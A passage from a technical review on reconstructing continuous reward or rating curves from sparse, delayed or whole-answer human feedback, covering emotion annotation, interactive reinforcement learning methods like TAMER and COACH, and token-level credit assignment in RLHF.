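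Players' judgements of accuracy did not differ significantly between the full recording and clips with previews, and Moon and colleagues conclude that the method preserved quality. But with 25 people, a modest loss could easily go undetected, and players wanted to correct almost one more segment on average in the curves from previewed clips than in those from the full recording.

The method saved effort but usually didn't save time. Clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, so watching them twice could take 136% of the recording's length. With previews, the method saves time only when the clips cover less than half the recording, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions and in 14 of 115 in the larger set of TopDown records.

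### How one slope can shift the rest of the curve

In PREFAB, ratings for each clip start again from zero and record only changes within that clip, so nothing fixes the level of one clip's ratings relative to the last. Ordinary straight-line interpolation does not have this weakness when filling gaps. It joins a known rating at each end of a gap, so an error in one gap cannot affect the next.

The algorithm takes the average slope of the second half of a clip and continues the curve at that slope until the next clip begins. It then adds the next clip's ratings to the value the curve has reached. Suppose a clip ends at 5 after rising by 0.5 per second, and the next clip starts ten seconds later. The player's arousal levels off at 5, but the curve climbs to 10. If the player then reports a rise of 2, the curve goes from 10 to 12 instead of from 5 to 7. Every value after that is 5 too high,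 even if the player rates the later clips perfectly, unless an error in the opposite direction cancels the excess.

In general, each gap adds an error equal to its length times the difference between the assumed slope and the true average slope. These errors accumulate because no later rating can correct the level.

This may explain why the reconstructed curves were only moderately accurate. Moon and colleagues clipped and filled the players' full ratings, then compared the results with the originals. The average concordance correlation was 0.67. This measure is 1 for identical curves and falls when one is higher, lower or more stretched than the other. Yet turning-point clips from the players' full ratings covered about 72% of the recording, so most of the changes in each reconstructed curve probably came directly from the player. Errors in the remaining 28% should not lower the correlation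 this much unless they also affect the parts that the player rated.

On two other measures, the curves scored 0.69 for ranking moments in the same order and 0.82 for similarity of shape after allowing for differences in timing. All three tests used ratings that players made while watching the full recording, so they can't show whether players would rate an isolated clip the same way.

At the start of each clip, it might help to ask the player how tense they felt compared with the end of the previous one. This would add one question per clip, but the answer would give the line a fixed point at both ends.

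### Letting a correction fade

Another approach starts with a complete curve from a program and uses human ratings to correct it. *An offset-drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation* (Dong and Zareei, 2026) does this for podcast conversations. A neural network predicted from the sound how aroused and how positive the speakers seemed in each four-second window. Human raters then reviewed some of the windows, and the researchers used the differences between the ratings and the predictions to adjust the rest.

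They divide the program's error in each window into two parts:

error = offset + drift

The offset stays the same throughout a section of the conversation, for example because the program always rates a certain speaker as too calm. The drift changes with the conversation and fades. With each new window, the expected drift shrinks to about 0.69 of its previous size for arousal and about 0.83 for positivity. If a review leads to an estimated offset of 5 points and a drift of 5 points in arousal, the correction starts at 10 points and falls to about 5.8 after 20 seconds. PREFAB would instead continue a rising line at the same slope for those 20 seconds.

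The method estimates both parts with a Kalman filter, a standard way to update an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. Dong and Zareei compared it with simpler rules on 168 sections of conversation that they had not used to train the program. The table shows the concordance correlation with the full human ratings when people reviewed every fifth window. Every row uses the human ratings for the reviewed windows, so the rows differ only in their estimates for the other 80%.

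| How reviews affected later windows | Arousal | Positivity |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Repeat the last correction | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Average all corrections so far | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Average them, with more weight on recent ones | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Estimate a fixed offset only | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Estimate an offset and a fading drift | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Repeating the last correction applies step-holding to the program's errors. This worked fairly well when reviews were frequent, but when people reviewed only one window in twenty, it more than doubled the error in arousal compared with making no correction. At that rate, a review of an unusual moment distorts more than a minute of predictions.

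Each human rating in this study was the average of six to eight people's ratings, so reviewing a fifth of the windows still took a lot of work. The researchers also used the same people's ratings as the correct answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning that group's habits. When Dong and Zareei simulated separate groups of reviewers and judges, the improvement shrank but remained significant.

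### Rebuilding a curve from comparisons

All these studies lack an independent record of what people really felt. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using videos of a green screen whose brightness changed over time. The researchers knew the exact brightness at every moment, so they could measure how well people's judgements recovered it.

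Instead of tracking the brightness with a slider, people saw three still frames and chose which of two was closer in shade to the third. An algorithm then gave each frame a position on a line so that the distances between frames matched as many answers as possible. If y(i) is the position of the reference frame and y(j) and y(k) are the positions of the two options, the model is

P(choose j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × ((y(i) − y(k))² − (y(i) − y(j))²)))

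where s reflects how consistently people answer. A value of 20 roughly fitted the people who answered the most questions. If the reference has a brightness of 0.2 and the options are 0.3 and 0.7, they should choose 0.3 about 99% of the time. If the options are 0.3 and 0.35, this falls to 56%. A person's inconsistency on close comparisons is therefore informative, because it shows that the two distances are similar. Placing the positions in order of time produces the curve.

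The researchers used one frame per second from two videos, 267 and 178 seconds long. The longer video alone allows 9.4 million different questions, so they asked a random 0.5% of the possible questions. The table compares the results with the better of two methods for combining viewers' real-time slider ratings. The errors are percentages of the brightness scale, calculated from the reported squared errors.

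| | Comparisons | Slider ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Longer video: typical error | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Longer video: correlation with true brightness | 0.975 | 0.906 |
| Shorter video: typical error | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Shorter video: correlation with true brightness | 0.971 | 0.975 |

Comparisons did much better than sliders on the longer video, which had sudden jumps and stretches of constant brightness. People using sliders tended to overshoot the jumps and had trouble holding steady. On the shorter video, where the brightness changed smoothly, the two methods did about equally well. Comparisons handled the jumps well because the algorithm ignores the order of the frames. It treats two neighbouring seconds just like two seconds from opposite ends of the video, so it doesn't assume the curve is smooth.

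The method also tolerates wrong answers. About 12% of the answers for the longer video and 18% for the shorter one contradicted the true brightness, but the correct answers outweighed them. Halving the number of questions made the results only slightly worse.

But these judgements were sparse only as a share of all possible questions. The 0.5% came to 47,052 questions for the longer video and 13,862 for the shorter one. At two cents each, answers for the longer video cost about $940. Each second of that video appeared in about 530 questions, so there were no gaps in time to fill.

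The answers also leave the scale and direction of the curve unknown. Doubling all the distances, moving every frame by the same amount, or turning the curve upside down would not change which of two frames is closer to a third. Mundnich and colleagues therefore stretched and shifted each curve to fit the true brightness before measuring the error. No true curve is available for feelings, so researchers would need at least a few ordinary ratings to set the scale and show which direction is up.

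People can judge a shade of green from a single still frame, but one frame of a conversation or a game may mean little without what came before it. Mundnich and colleagues suggest comparing short sequences instead, which would make each question slower to answer. Developers could still use a few of these comparisons to set the rating levels of clips relative to each other in a method like PREFAB, where players have already rated the changes within each clip.

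### A value curve from a single correction

The sparsest human signal in this group of studies is a single interruption. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 occasions on which people stopped a robot arm and corrected its movement. The 120 participants were supervising the robot as it picked up and placed objects. They did not rate it before stopping it, but the timing suggests that they had become dissatisfied. Wang turned this timing into a curve of how good the robot's behaviour seemed at each moment before the correction.

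An interruption gives no ratings to interpolate, so Wang had to assume the shape of the curve, and tested two options. In the first, value falls at every step until the person intervenes. In the second, it rises to a peak and then falls, which is based partly on the peak-end rule. Each shape implies which of two neighbouring moments was better. A neural network learns from these comparisons to give higher values to the better moments, using features such as the robot's distance from its goal and how directly it is moving there.

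The peak-and-drop version also has to estimate when the peak occurred. The program starts with a guessed peak time for each recording, trains the network on the resulting comparisons, moves each peak to a high point in the network's values, and repeats until the peaks stop moving.

Since nobody can observe the true value curve, Wang tested the learned values indirectly. One test measured how well the values helped a program infer where the person wanted the robot to go. The score is the difference between the program's probabilities and a target centred on the correct place, so lower is better. The other test used the values to predict how many seconds remained before the person intervened.

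| Assumed shape before the correction | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Steady decline did better on both tests, although the margins of error for the goal scores overlap slightly. Shuffling the order of the values made the timing predictions worse for both shapes, so the predictions depended on how the values changed over time. Neither version did significantly worse on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

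These results don't show that people's opinions declined steadily. A network trained to produce falling values until the correction works much like a countdown, which would predict the correction well even if the person had been satisfied until the last second. Every recording in the test also ended in a correction, so the network wasn't tested on recordings in which nobody intervened. The peak-and-drop version may have done worse only because it had to estimate an extra unknown for each recording.

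The safer shape for a reward probably depends on how the failure happens. If a robot moves smoothly towards the wrong place from the start, a steady decline is reasonable. If an agent plays well until it suddenly falls into a pit, a steady decline underrates its good moves, just as a straight line between ratings would. The peak-and-drop shape avoids this if the program puts the peak in the right place. Wang did not use the values to train a robot, so their effect on behaviour is unknown.

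Wang also compared each moment of the person's corrected movement with the movement it replaced. The error in inferring the goal fell to 0.073, less than half that of steady decline, but the error in predicting when people would intervene was higher, at 1.18 seconds. How someone corrects a robot seems to be better evidence of what they want than the moments before the correction, so it is risky to invent a detailed history from the timing alone.

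### Where the missing information came from

Knowledge of the stimulus and a person's own ratings seem to provide different information. In Dong and Zareei's study, the sound of the conversation gave a rough shape, and the reviews mainly corrected its level. With a fifth of the windows reviewed, the fixed offset alone accounted for 78% to 91% of the total reduction in error. Factorisation similarly estimates each viewer's usual level, which an average of other viewers cannot do. PREFAB, by contrast, collected good information about local changes but did not preserve the level.

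For a developer with few human ratings, this suggests using some of them to check the overall level of a reward signal instead of using them all on the most dramatic moments. Knox and colleagues' analysis showed that the level can matter a great deal when an agent has to reach a goal.

There is less evidence on where to place ratings. Dong and Zareei got better results with evenly spaced reviews than with randomly spaced ones, with concordance of 0.58 against 0.56 for arousal and 0.52 against 0.48 for positivity. Random placement leaves some long gaps, during which the estimate of the drift fades. Moon and colleagues found turning points better than chance, but did not test whether ratings at those points produce a more accurate curve than the same number of evenly spaced ratings.

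A developer could test where ratings should be placed by deleting ratings from complete records and comparing equal numbers kept at predicted turning points, at even intervals and at random. The best placement probably depends on how the gaps are filled, and repeating the test with different rules for filling them would check this. Drawing straight lines between ratings requires ratings at the turning points, while a program that already predicts the turns from the recording may only need an occasional rating to check the level it predicts.

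## What happens when a rating arrives after the event it is about?

Every method for filling the gaps between ratings has to assign each rating to a moment. A computer records when a rating arrives, but the rating describes something slightly earlier, because a person first has to notice an event, decide what to think of it and move a hand. This reaction lag differs between people, tasks, and even events in the same recording.

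A constant lag does little harm to most time-intensity results. It makes a drink's sweetness seem to peak later, but it doesn't change the height of the peak or the area under the curve. If a panellist responds one second late to each of two lemonades, the difference between the lemonades' times to peak is still correct. Lag is a bigger problem for a reward signal, because the agent keeps acting during the lag and the training algorithm has to match each rating to an action.

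### Estimating and correcting the lag

Much of the work on reaction lag comes from researchers who train programs to predict people's emotion ratings from speech or video. When ratings arrive late, the program learns to connect each one with the wrong sound or facial expression. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) reports that the lag can exceed three seconds.

The simplest correction moves all the ratings earlier by the same amount. Researchers often try many shifts and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions. *Speech, Head, and Eye-based Cues for Continuous Affect Prediction* (2019) tried shifts from 0 to 4.4 seconds in steps of 0.2. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost, 2019) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which the best shift was four seconds for arousal and two for positivity. Moving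 a hand takes equally long in both cases, so the best shift probably reflects more than reaction time. People may wait until they are sure a speaker is getting excited before they report it.

Another way to choose the shift is to maximise the mutual information between the ratings and the recording, which measures how much one reveals about the other. When Mariooryad and colleagues did this, their program's accuracy improved by 7% in relative terms, for example from 60% to about 64%. But the extra calculation may not be necessary. Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, note that a simple constant shift did as well most of the time in Mariooryad and colleagues' own tests.

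More flexible methods let the lag vary. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) describes one that stretches and compresses time to fit each person's ratings. It also describes one that uses a filter to correct for lag and for a habit of rating too high or using too much of the scale. Khorram and colleagues trained a neural network to predict emotion from speech and learn the lags at the same time. The network passes its predictions through several filters, each with its own learned delay, so that different kinds of sound can have different lags.

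This network needed at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for positivity, and delays longer than 7.5 seconds didn't help. Laughter needed shorter delays than other speech, perhaps because people recognise it quickly. The result is good evidence that lag varies, but it doesn't show how many different lags people have, because extra delays also give the network more freedom to fit the data.

All these methods estimate the lag from the ratings they are meant to correct. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues measured it more directly. They asked 48 people to hold down a key whenever they perceived laughter in short recordings from a networking event. Everyone rated six of the same recordings, in which the researchers had already marked exactly when laughter began and ended. Comparing the key presses with these marks gave each person's average delay, which the researchers subtracted from the timing of that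 person's other ratings. The average laugh lasted only 1.14 seconds, so someone who was a second late would have marked almost none of it correctly.

Test events like these would also be useful for live feedback on agents, but they should resemble the events that trainers will judge. If people react faster to laughter than to subtler changes, a lag measured with laughter would be too short for the rest of a conversation. Similarly, a lag measured with an obvious crash might be shorter than the time a trainer takes to notice that a robot is drifting off course.

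### How half a second can reverse a reward

Suppose an agent alternates between good and bad actions every half second. A trainer rates good actions +1 and bad actions −1, always half a second late. The +1 for a good action arrives during the bad action that follows, and the −1 for that bad action arrives during the next good one. If the program assigns each rating to whatever the agent is doing when the rating arrives, every action after the first gets the wrong sign, and the agent learns the opposite of what the trainer wants.

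The harm depends on how quickly the behaviour changes. If the behaviour alternated between good and bad every five seconds, the same lag would reverse the reward for only the first half second of each stretch, and good behaviour would still earn +0.8 on average. A lag that hardly matters when people rate chewing gum can therefore ruin the training of a fast-moving robot.

Shifting the ratings by the wrong amount can be as bad as not shifting them. In the original example, shifting them half a second earlier fixes every sign, but shifting them a full second earlier makes every sign wrong again.

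### Spreading a rating over recent actions

TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, avoids relying on a single shift. It learns to predict how the trainer will rate each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. When a rating arrives, TAMER divides it among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain the rule. If an action starts at time s and ends at time e, and a rating arrives at time h, then

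the action's share of the rating = the probability that the delay is between h − e and h − s

For example, suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action is too recent to be the one rated, so the three previous actions each receive a third of the rating.

The choice of distribution can greatly affect learning. Deep TAMER, a 2018 version that uses a neural network, learned a bowling game well when it spread each rating evenly over delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds. According to Poole and Lee, it did much worse with a gamma distribution, which rises to a peak and then tails off. The wide spread probably suits bowling because one decision can affect the next several seconds. In the half-second example, the same spread would mix good and bad actions so thoroughly that a good action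 would earn only about +0.03.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, took a different approach with an algorithm called COACH, which first shifts each rating back by a fixed number of steps. Their wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they shifted the feedback by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They cite evidence that people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the shift covers only the shortest delays. COACH also uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions, to apply the feedback to earlier decisions.

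For each action, the program calculates g, the change to the policy's settings that would make the action more likely. It then updates the trace and the policy:

trace = λ × old trace + g

new settings = old settings + α × feedback × trace

Here α controls how quickly the policy changes, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the trace fades. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the credit an action gets halves about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4 they set it to 0.9999, so the credit takes almost four minutes to halve. This allowed a trainer to reward a long sequence, such as turning towards a cylinder, driving to it and stopping. But an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70% as much credit as one just taken, whether or not it had helped.

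The table shows how these corrections would work in the half-second example. The last column is the average reward for a good action. The correct value is +1, and a negative value trains the agent to avoid good behaviour. For the trace, the credit from each rating is scaled to add up to 1.

| Correction | Reward for a good action |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Shift by 0.2 s | −0.2 |
| Shift by 0.2 s, then COACH's shorter trace | about +0.15 |
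| Spread evenly over delays of 0.2–0.8 s | +0.4 |
| Shift by 0.5 s | +1 |
| Shift by 1 s | −1 |

An exact shift is best if the developer knows the lag and it never varies. Spreading the rating over a range of possible lags weakens the signal but is safer when the lag is uncertain. It gets the sign right in this example because the true lag is in the middle of the assumed range.

Later systems adapted these ideas to slower tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents in the video game Minecraft with a version of COACH. They shifted feedback by one step. Each step lasted just over a second, so the correction was about five times as long as the robot's, and they could not adjust it more finely.

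Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, had people press buttons to approve or disapprove while an agent carried out their typed instructions. They moved each press 0.2 seconds earlier, but only about 63% of the actions then had a reward. They then gave most unrewarded actions the next reward that appeared within eight actions. This raised the share to about 82%, while the rate of wrong rewards in a hand-checked sample stayed at about 7%. Over eleven rounds of training, the agent's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, although some of this came from people learning how to instruct it. Copying rewards backwards was probably safe here because a wrong turn usually leads to several wrong steps in a row, but it would have failed in the half-second example.

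### When a rating depends on what came before

Even a perfectly timed rating may not describe the current action alone. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain squares, but had secretly scripted the dog's behaviour. In the third run, the dog avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour in every group. In the first two runs, it had done worse than this, the same, or better, depending on the group.

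People then rated the same first step of the third run on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously done worse, −18.3 if it had done the same and −10.8 if it had done better. No time shift can correct for these differences, because people judged the step against the dog's earlier behaviour.

COACH treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, so a positive rating always makes the action more likely, even if the rating is smaller than earlier ones. TAMER instead treats ratings as examples of how much reward the action should get. In one demonstration, researchers taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave a single reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its estimate of how good that action was, and the robot drove forward.

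COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried, but TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did all the training and used methods that suited COACH, so this is weak evidence about how the algorithms would work for other people. The dog experiment is better evidence of the underlying problem, because the step was the same each time and only what came before it differed.

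### What happens if the program ignores or misjudges the delay?

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested delay on its own in *DQN-TAMER* by replacing the trainer with a program. An agent moved through a small maze, and the program gave +1 if a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 if not. In the tests with delay, the feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60%, and two steps late 10%. The agent also received a reward from the game for reaching the goal.

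Adding the feedback to the game's reward helped the agent learn when there was no delay. When the feedback was late but the agent treated it as immediate, the agent did only about as well as one with no feedback. These maze results show a lost benefit but no harm, although Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful. The reversal in the half-second example happens only if behaviour keeps switching. An agent heading towards its goal often makes several good moves in a row, so a late rating may also be correct for the next move.

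Their own algorithm, DQN-TAMER, predicts the game's reward and the trainer's feedback separately. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two predictions and gradually reduces the weight on the feedback. Like TAMER, it divides each rating among recent actions. The researchers deliberately gave it the wrong delay distribution, in which delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, and it still learned better than the other methods. But the error was small, since the assumed delay averaged 1 step and the true delay averaged 0.8. The test therefore does not show how well the algorithm would learn if a developer misjudged the delay by several steps.

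The algorithm also kept improving after the feedback stopped at 30 episodes, because it could still learn from the game's reward. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the trainer, stagnated. But Poole and Lee warn that simulated feedback may not represent human feedback, which tends to be too positive and changes as the agent improves. The simulated trainer would have rated the dog's step the same way whatever the dog had done before.

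### One delay for fifty trainers

GUIDE is the closest match to a time-intensity panel. The position of the trainer's mouse gives a rating at every moment, so Zhang and colleagues did not have to guess which actions an occasional button press referred to. They assumed a fixed delay of two seconds for bowling and one second for finding treasure in a maze and for hide-and-seek. They chose these delays by trying the games themselves and did not measure the delays of the 50 people who later took part.

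The timings in *Pref-GUIDE* imply that the program recorded a rating every half second, so a one-second shift matches each rating to behaviour two rating intervals earlier. If a trainer's lag were half a second longer than assumed, each rating would be applied to behaviour half a second after the behaviour the trainer was rating.

The participants had no experience with the games or the algorithm. In the two maze games, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm with only the game's rewards, and they reached those agents' level in about half the time. Averaged over all 50 participants, GUIDE was up to 40 points better than an improved version of Deep TAMER. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

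These are good results for a short session with untrained people, but they do not show that the fixed delay was correct. GUIDE also used finer ratings than Deep TAMER and combined them with the game's rewards, which Deep TAMER does not use. A better test would compare no delay correction, the fixed delay, and a delay measured for each trainer, while keeping everything else the same.

There is some evidence that differences in lag between participants mattered. Before the experiment, participants took a test of how quickly they clicked when the screen changed colour. Those with faster reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because fast responses match the feedback to the right actions. However, they compared several abilities with performance in several games, so this correlation could be due to chance. People with quick reflexes may also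 be better at judging a fast game.

### Live feedback since 2025

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses the same 50 people's ratings to deal with a different timing problem. The same person often gave similar behaviour very different ratings at different times in a session. The paper suggests that trainers become stricter as the agent improves, as in the dog experiment. Variable lag could also have contributed, since it can give similar actions different ratings.

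One method compares ratings only within five-second windows, because a trainer's standards should change little in that time. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If the two ratings in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program treats them as equal. Otherwise, it records a preference for the higher-rated behaviour, and a reward model learns from these preferences.

For the 15 trainers who scored highest on the ability tests, the reward models trained this way produced better agents than GUIDE did in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Combining the models of all 50 trainers gave the best results and beat rewards designed by experts in the two maze games.

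Comparing nearby ratings removes slow drift but not lag. If the trainer in the half-second example is half a second late and the program doesn't correct for it, the program will pick the bad action whenever it compares a good action with the bad one beside it. Shortening the window would not help, because both ratings are late by the same amount.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied supervisors who take control when an agent makes a mistake. Late takeovers cause an additional problem. If a driver takes over just before a car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not to stay on the road. Moving the takeover earlier in the data cannot fix this, because the driver never demonstrated the earlier correction.

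The researchers measured the effect with a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the supervisor. To create longer delays, they let more error accumulate before the program took over. With training sets of the same size, the robot's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, a total drop of about a fifth.

One remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards how late they took over. In a driving game, human experts labelled each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The algorithm then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led a tolerant supervisor to take over was probably worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor allowed to continue. From many such comparisons, the algorithm learns which actions to avoid, including those well before the takeover.

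On a simulated motorway, this reduced the share of drives that ended in a crash or with the car leaving the road.

| Training method | Drives that ended early |
|---|---|
| Treat the moments just before each takeover as bad | 100% |
| Copy the expert's actions only | 85% |
| Delay labels, rough version | 58% |
| Delay labels, without extra unsupervised drives | 50% |
| Delay labels, full method | 34% |

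The fairest comparison is between 85% and 50%, because the full method also learned from extra drives that nobody supervised. The rough labels recorded how tolerant the researchers had asked the expert to be, rather than how late the expert reported being. These labels still helped, but the gap suggests that asking the expert directly about lateness is useful. The benefits were smaller in the other driving tasks. At a roundabout, for example, the full method reduced early endings to 24%, from 36% with copying alone.

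### Can eligibility traces make a system overvalue peaks?

Traces help a system connect late feedback with earlier actions, but they can also introduce an error. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found that a small neural network with a trace could value a path with one large reward above a path with more total reward. A program generated the rewards, so human memory and reaction time were not involved.

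The network had to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The peak path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps, for a total of 16. Each reward counted 5% less for every step of waiting, so the correct values were 16.05 for the steady path and 12.81 for the peak path.

In this kind of learning, the network compares its estimate at each step with the reward it receives plus its discounted estimate for the next step:

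error = reward + 0.95 × value of next step − value of current step

The network changes its estimates to reduce this error, and the trace determines how far back along the path the error has an effect. When λ is 0, the error affects only the current step, and when λ is 1, it affects the whole path. The bias appeared at intermediate values of λ, between about 0.15 and 0.50, where the network valued the peak path more highly even after 1,000 practice runs.

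Veselý and colleagues explain the bias in terms of the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a larger error produces a proportionally larger change, so a reward of 10 can greatly alter a network that uses the same connections to value both paths. RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser, divides each change by the typical size of recent ones, which limits the effect of a sudden large error. When the researchers switched to RMSprop, the bias disappeared.

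Another possible explanation is the position of the peak. In the training formula, the weight on each step's error is multiplied by λ for each step after the first. If λ is 0.3, the third step has 9% of the first step's weight, and the tenth has 0.002%. The network would therefore learn about the early peak much faster than about the later steps, which provide almost two-thirds of the steady path's value. A standard trace would instead weight each step by how recently the network visited it. Repeating the experiment with the peak at the eighth step would show whether the network favours large rewards or early ones.

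The result is therefore a reason to check systems that combine traces with plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show that live feedback generally produces this bias. GUIDE uses Adam and DQN-TAMER uses RMSprop, both adaptive optimisers. COACH uses a trace with simple updates, but it multiplies the trace by the trainer's feedback rather than by a prediction error, and its policy was not a deep network. Veselý and colleagues call adaptive optimisation necessary for accurate values, a much stronger conclusion than one tiny network and two paths can support.

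The researchers also suggest that a similar mechanism might explain the peak-end rule in people, but they collected no human data to test the link. The outcomes are alike, but the network developed its bias over many repetitions, while people showed the pattern after a single experience of cold water, or after just reading a list of discomfort ratings. The researchers also did not test the "end" part of the rule, because they did not compare the peak path, which finished with a reward of 6, with a path that had the same peak and a worse ending.

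## How does one verdict on a finished answer become a signal for every word?

A late rating of a game still refers to a particular moment, even if a program has to estimate which one. But a labeller choosing between two chatbot answers judges each one as a whole, and the reward model also scores whole answers. Nobody has rated the individual sentences or words, so there are no ratings to interpolate between.

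The policy still needs a signal for each word, because it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers typically assign the whole score to the last token, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *TGDPO*. That position is only a convention, although a time-intensity curve of the same shape would describe an answer that was worthless until its final word. The penalty for drifting from the starting model does give every token its own number, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this number contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

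One verdict may cover a lot of text. Working out which of the model's choices earned the reward is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts a typical answer in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. In one test of software engineering, AI agents used about 131,000 tokens per task over 64 turns.

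### Who or what gives the verdict

People no longer give all the verdicts. A model can compare answers in place of a labeller, or grade an answer against a list of criteria. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the result.

No published figure gives the shares of preferences and automatic checks in current training, and Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Two documented recipes use different mixes. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. These counts do not give shares of training, because the model can generate many answers to one checkable prompt. DeepSeek-R1 relied mainly on a long stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, then finished with a mixture of checks and reward models trained on preferences.

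Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Companies still value human data highly, Lambert reports, and no study has measured the best balance of human and model data across a broad range of tasks.

The source of the verdict usually makes little difference to credit assignment. A program that runs ten tests on a piece of code may give partial credit for passing seven, but it still gives one number after the policy has finished writing.

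### The same credit for every word

The simplest solution is to give every word in an answer the same credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, does this. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so every word in the correct answers gets 0.75 and every word in the wrong ones gets −0.25. The algorithm then divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. The result is called the advantage because it measures how much better an answer did than the group's average.

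Giving every word in an answer the same credit can work because the policy writes a huge number of answers. A useful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its credit is positive on average, while the credit for an irrelevant word tends to cancel out. The method becomes less efficient as answers get longer. Zhang's survey describes an agent that makes one bad decision on its third turn, and dozens of sensible actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

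A mistake can earn positive credit. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query that is right except for the column it selects. Several checks contribute to the reward. The query fails the check on its result, but the credit from the other checks outweighs that penalty, so the training algorithm reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. To fix this, the paper has the model process the answer twice, with and without the information from one check, and compares how likely each word is. The words whose likelihood changes receive most of the credit or blame from that check.

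### Passing credit backwards

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, gives different words different credit. It uses a second network to estimate, at each point in an answer, how much reward is still to come. Let V(t) be this estimate just before word t. A method called generalised advantage estimation then calculates

error(t) = reward(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

credit(t) = error(t) + λ × error(t+1) + λ² × error(t+2) + …

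The first line measures how much the expected reward changed when the policy wrote word t. The second adds the changes at later words, with less weight on those further away. After the last word, V is zero because no reward remains. As is usual for language models, future rewards are not discounted, so λ alone controls how quickly credit fades, much as it does in an eligibility trace. Developers commonly set λ to 0.95.

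If the value estimates are all zero, the only error comes from the final reward, and credit simply shrinks with distance from the end. For a reward of 1:

| Words before the end | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 |

This gives most of the credit to the last few dozen words, whether or not they mattered. A good value estimate changes that. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem until it finds the right method, which raises the chance to 90%. It then writes another 1,000 words and gets the right answer, for a reward of 1. The error is 0.4 at the word where it finds the method, so that word gets a credit of 0.4 however much text follows. The error at the end is 0.1. If another word had lowered the chance from 90% to 30%, it would get about −0.6, even if the policy recovered much later and solved the problem.

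The value estimates, plotted against time, are the closest thing in standard RLHF to a time-intensity curve. But the curve forecasts the final verdict, and the network learns to make that forecast from the final scores of many other answers, somewhat as Jolly and colleagues' method filled in one viewer's ratings from other viewers' records. The credit also resembles the regret in Knox and colleagues' preference model, except that it compares a choice with what the policy would normally achieve, not the best it could achieve.

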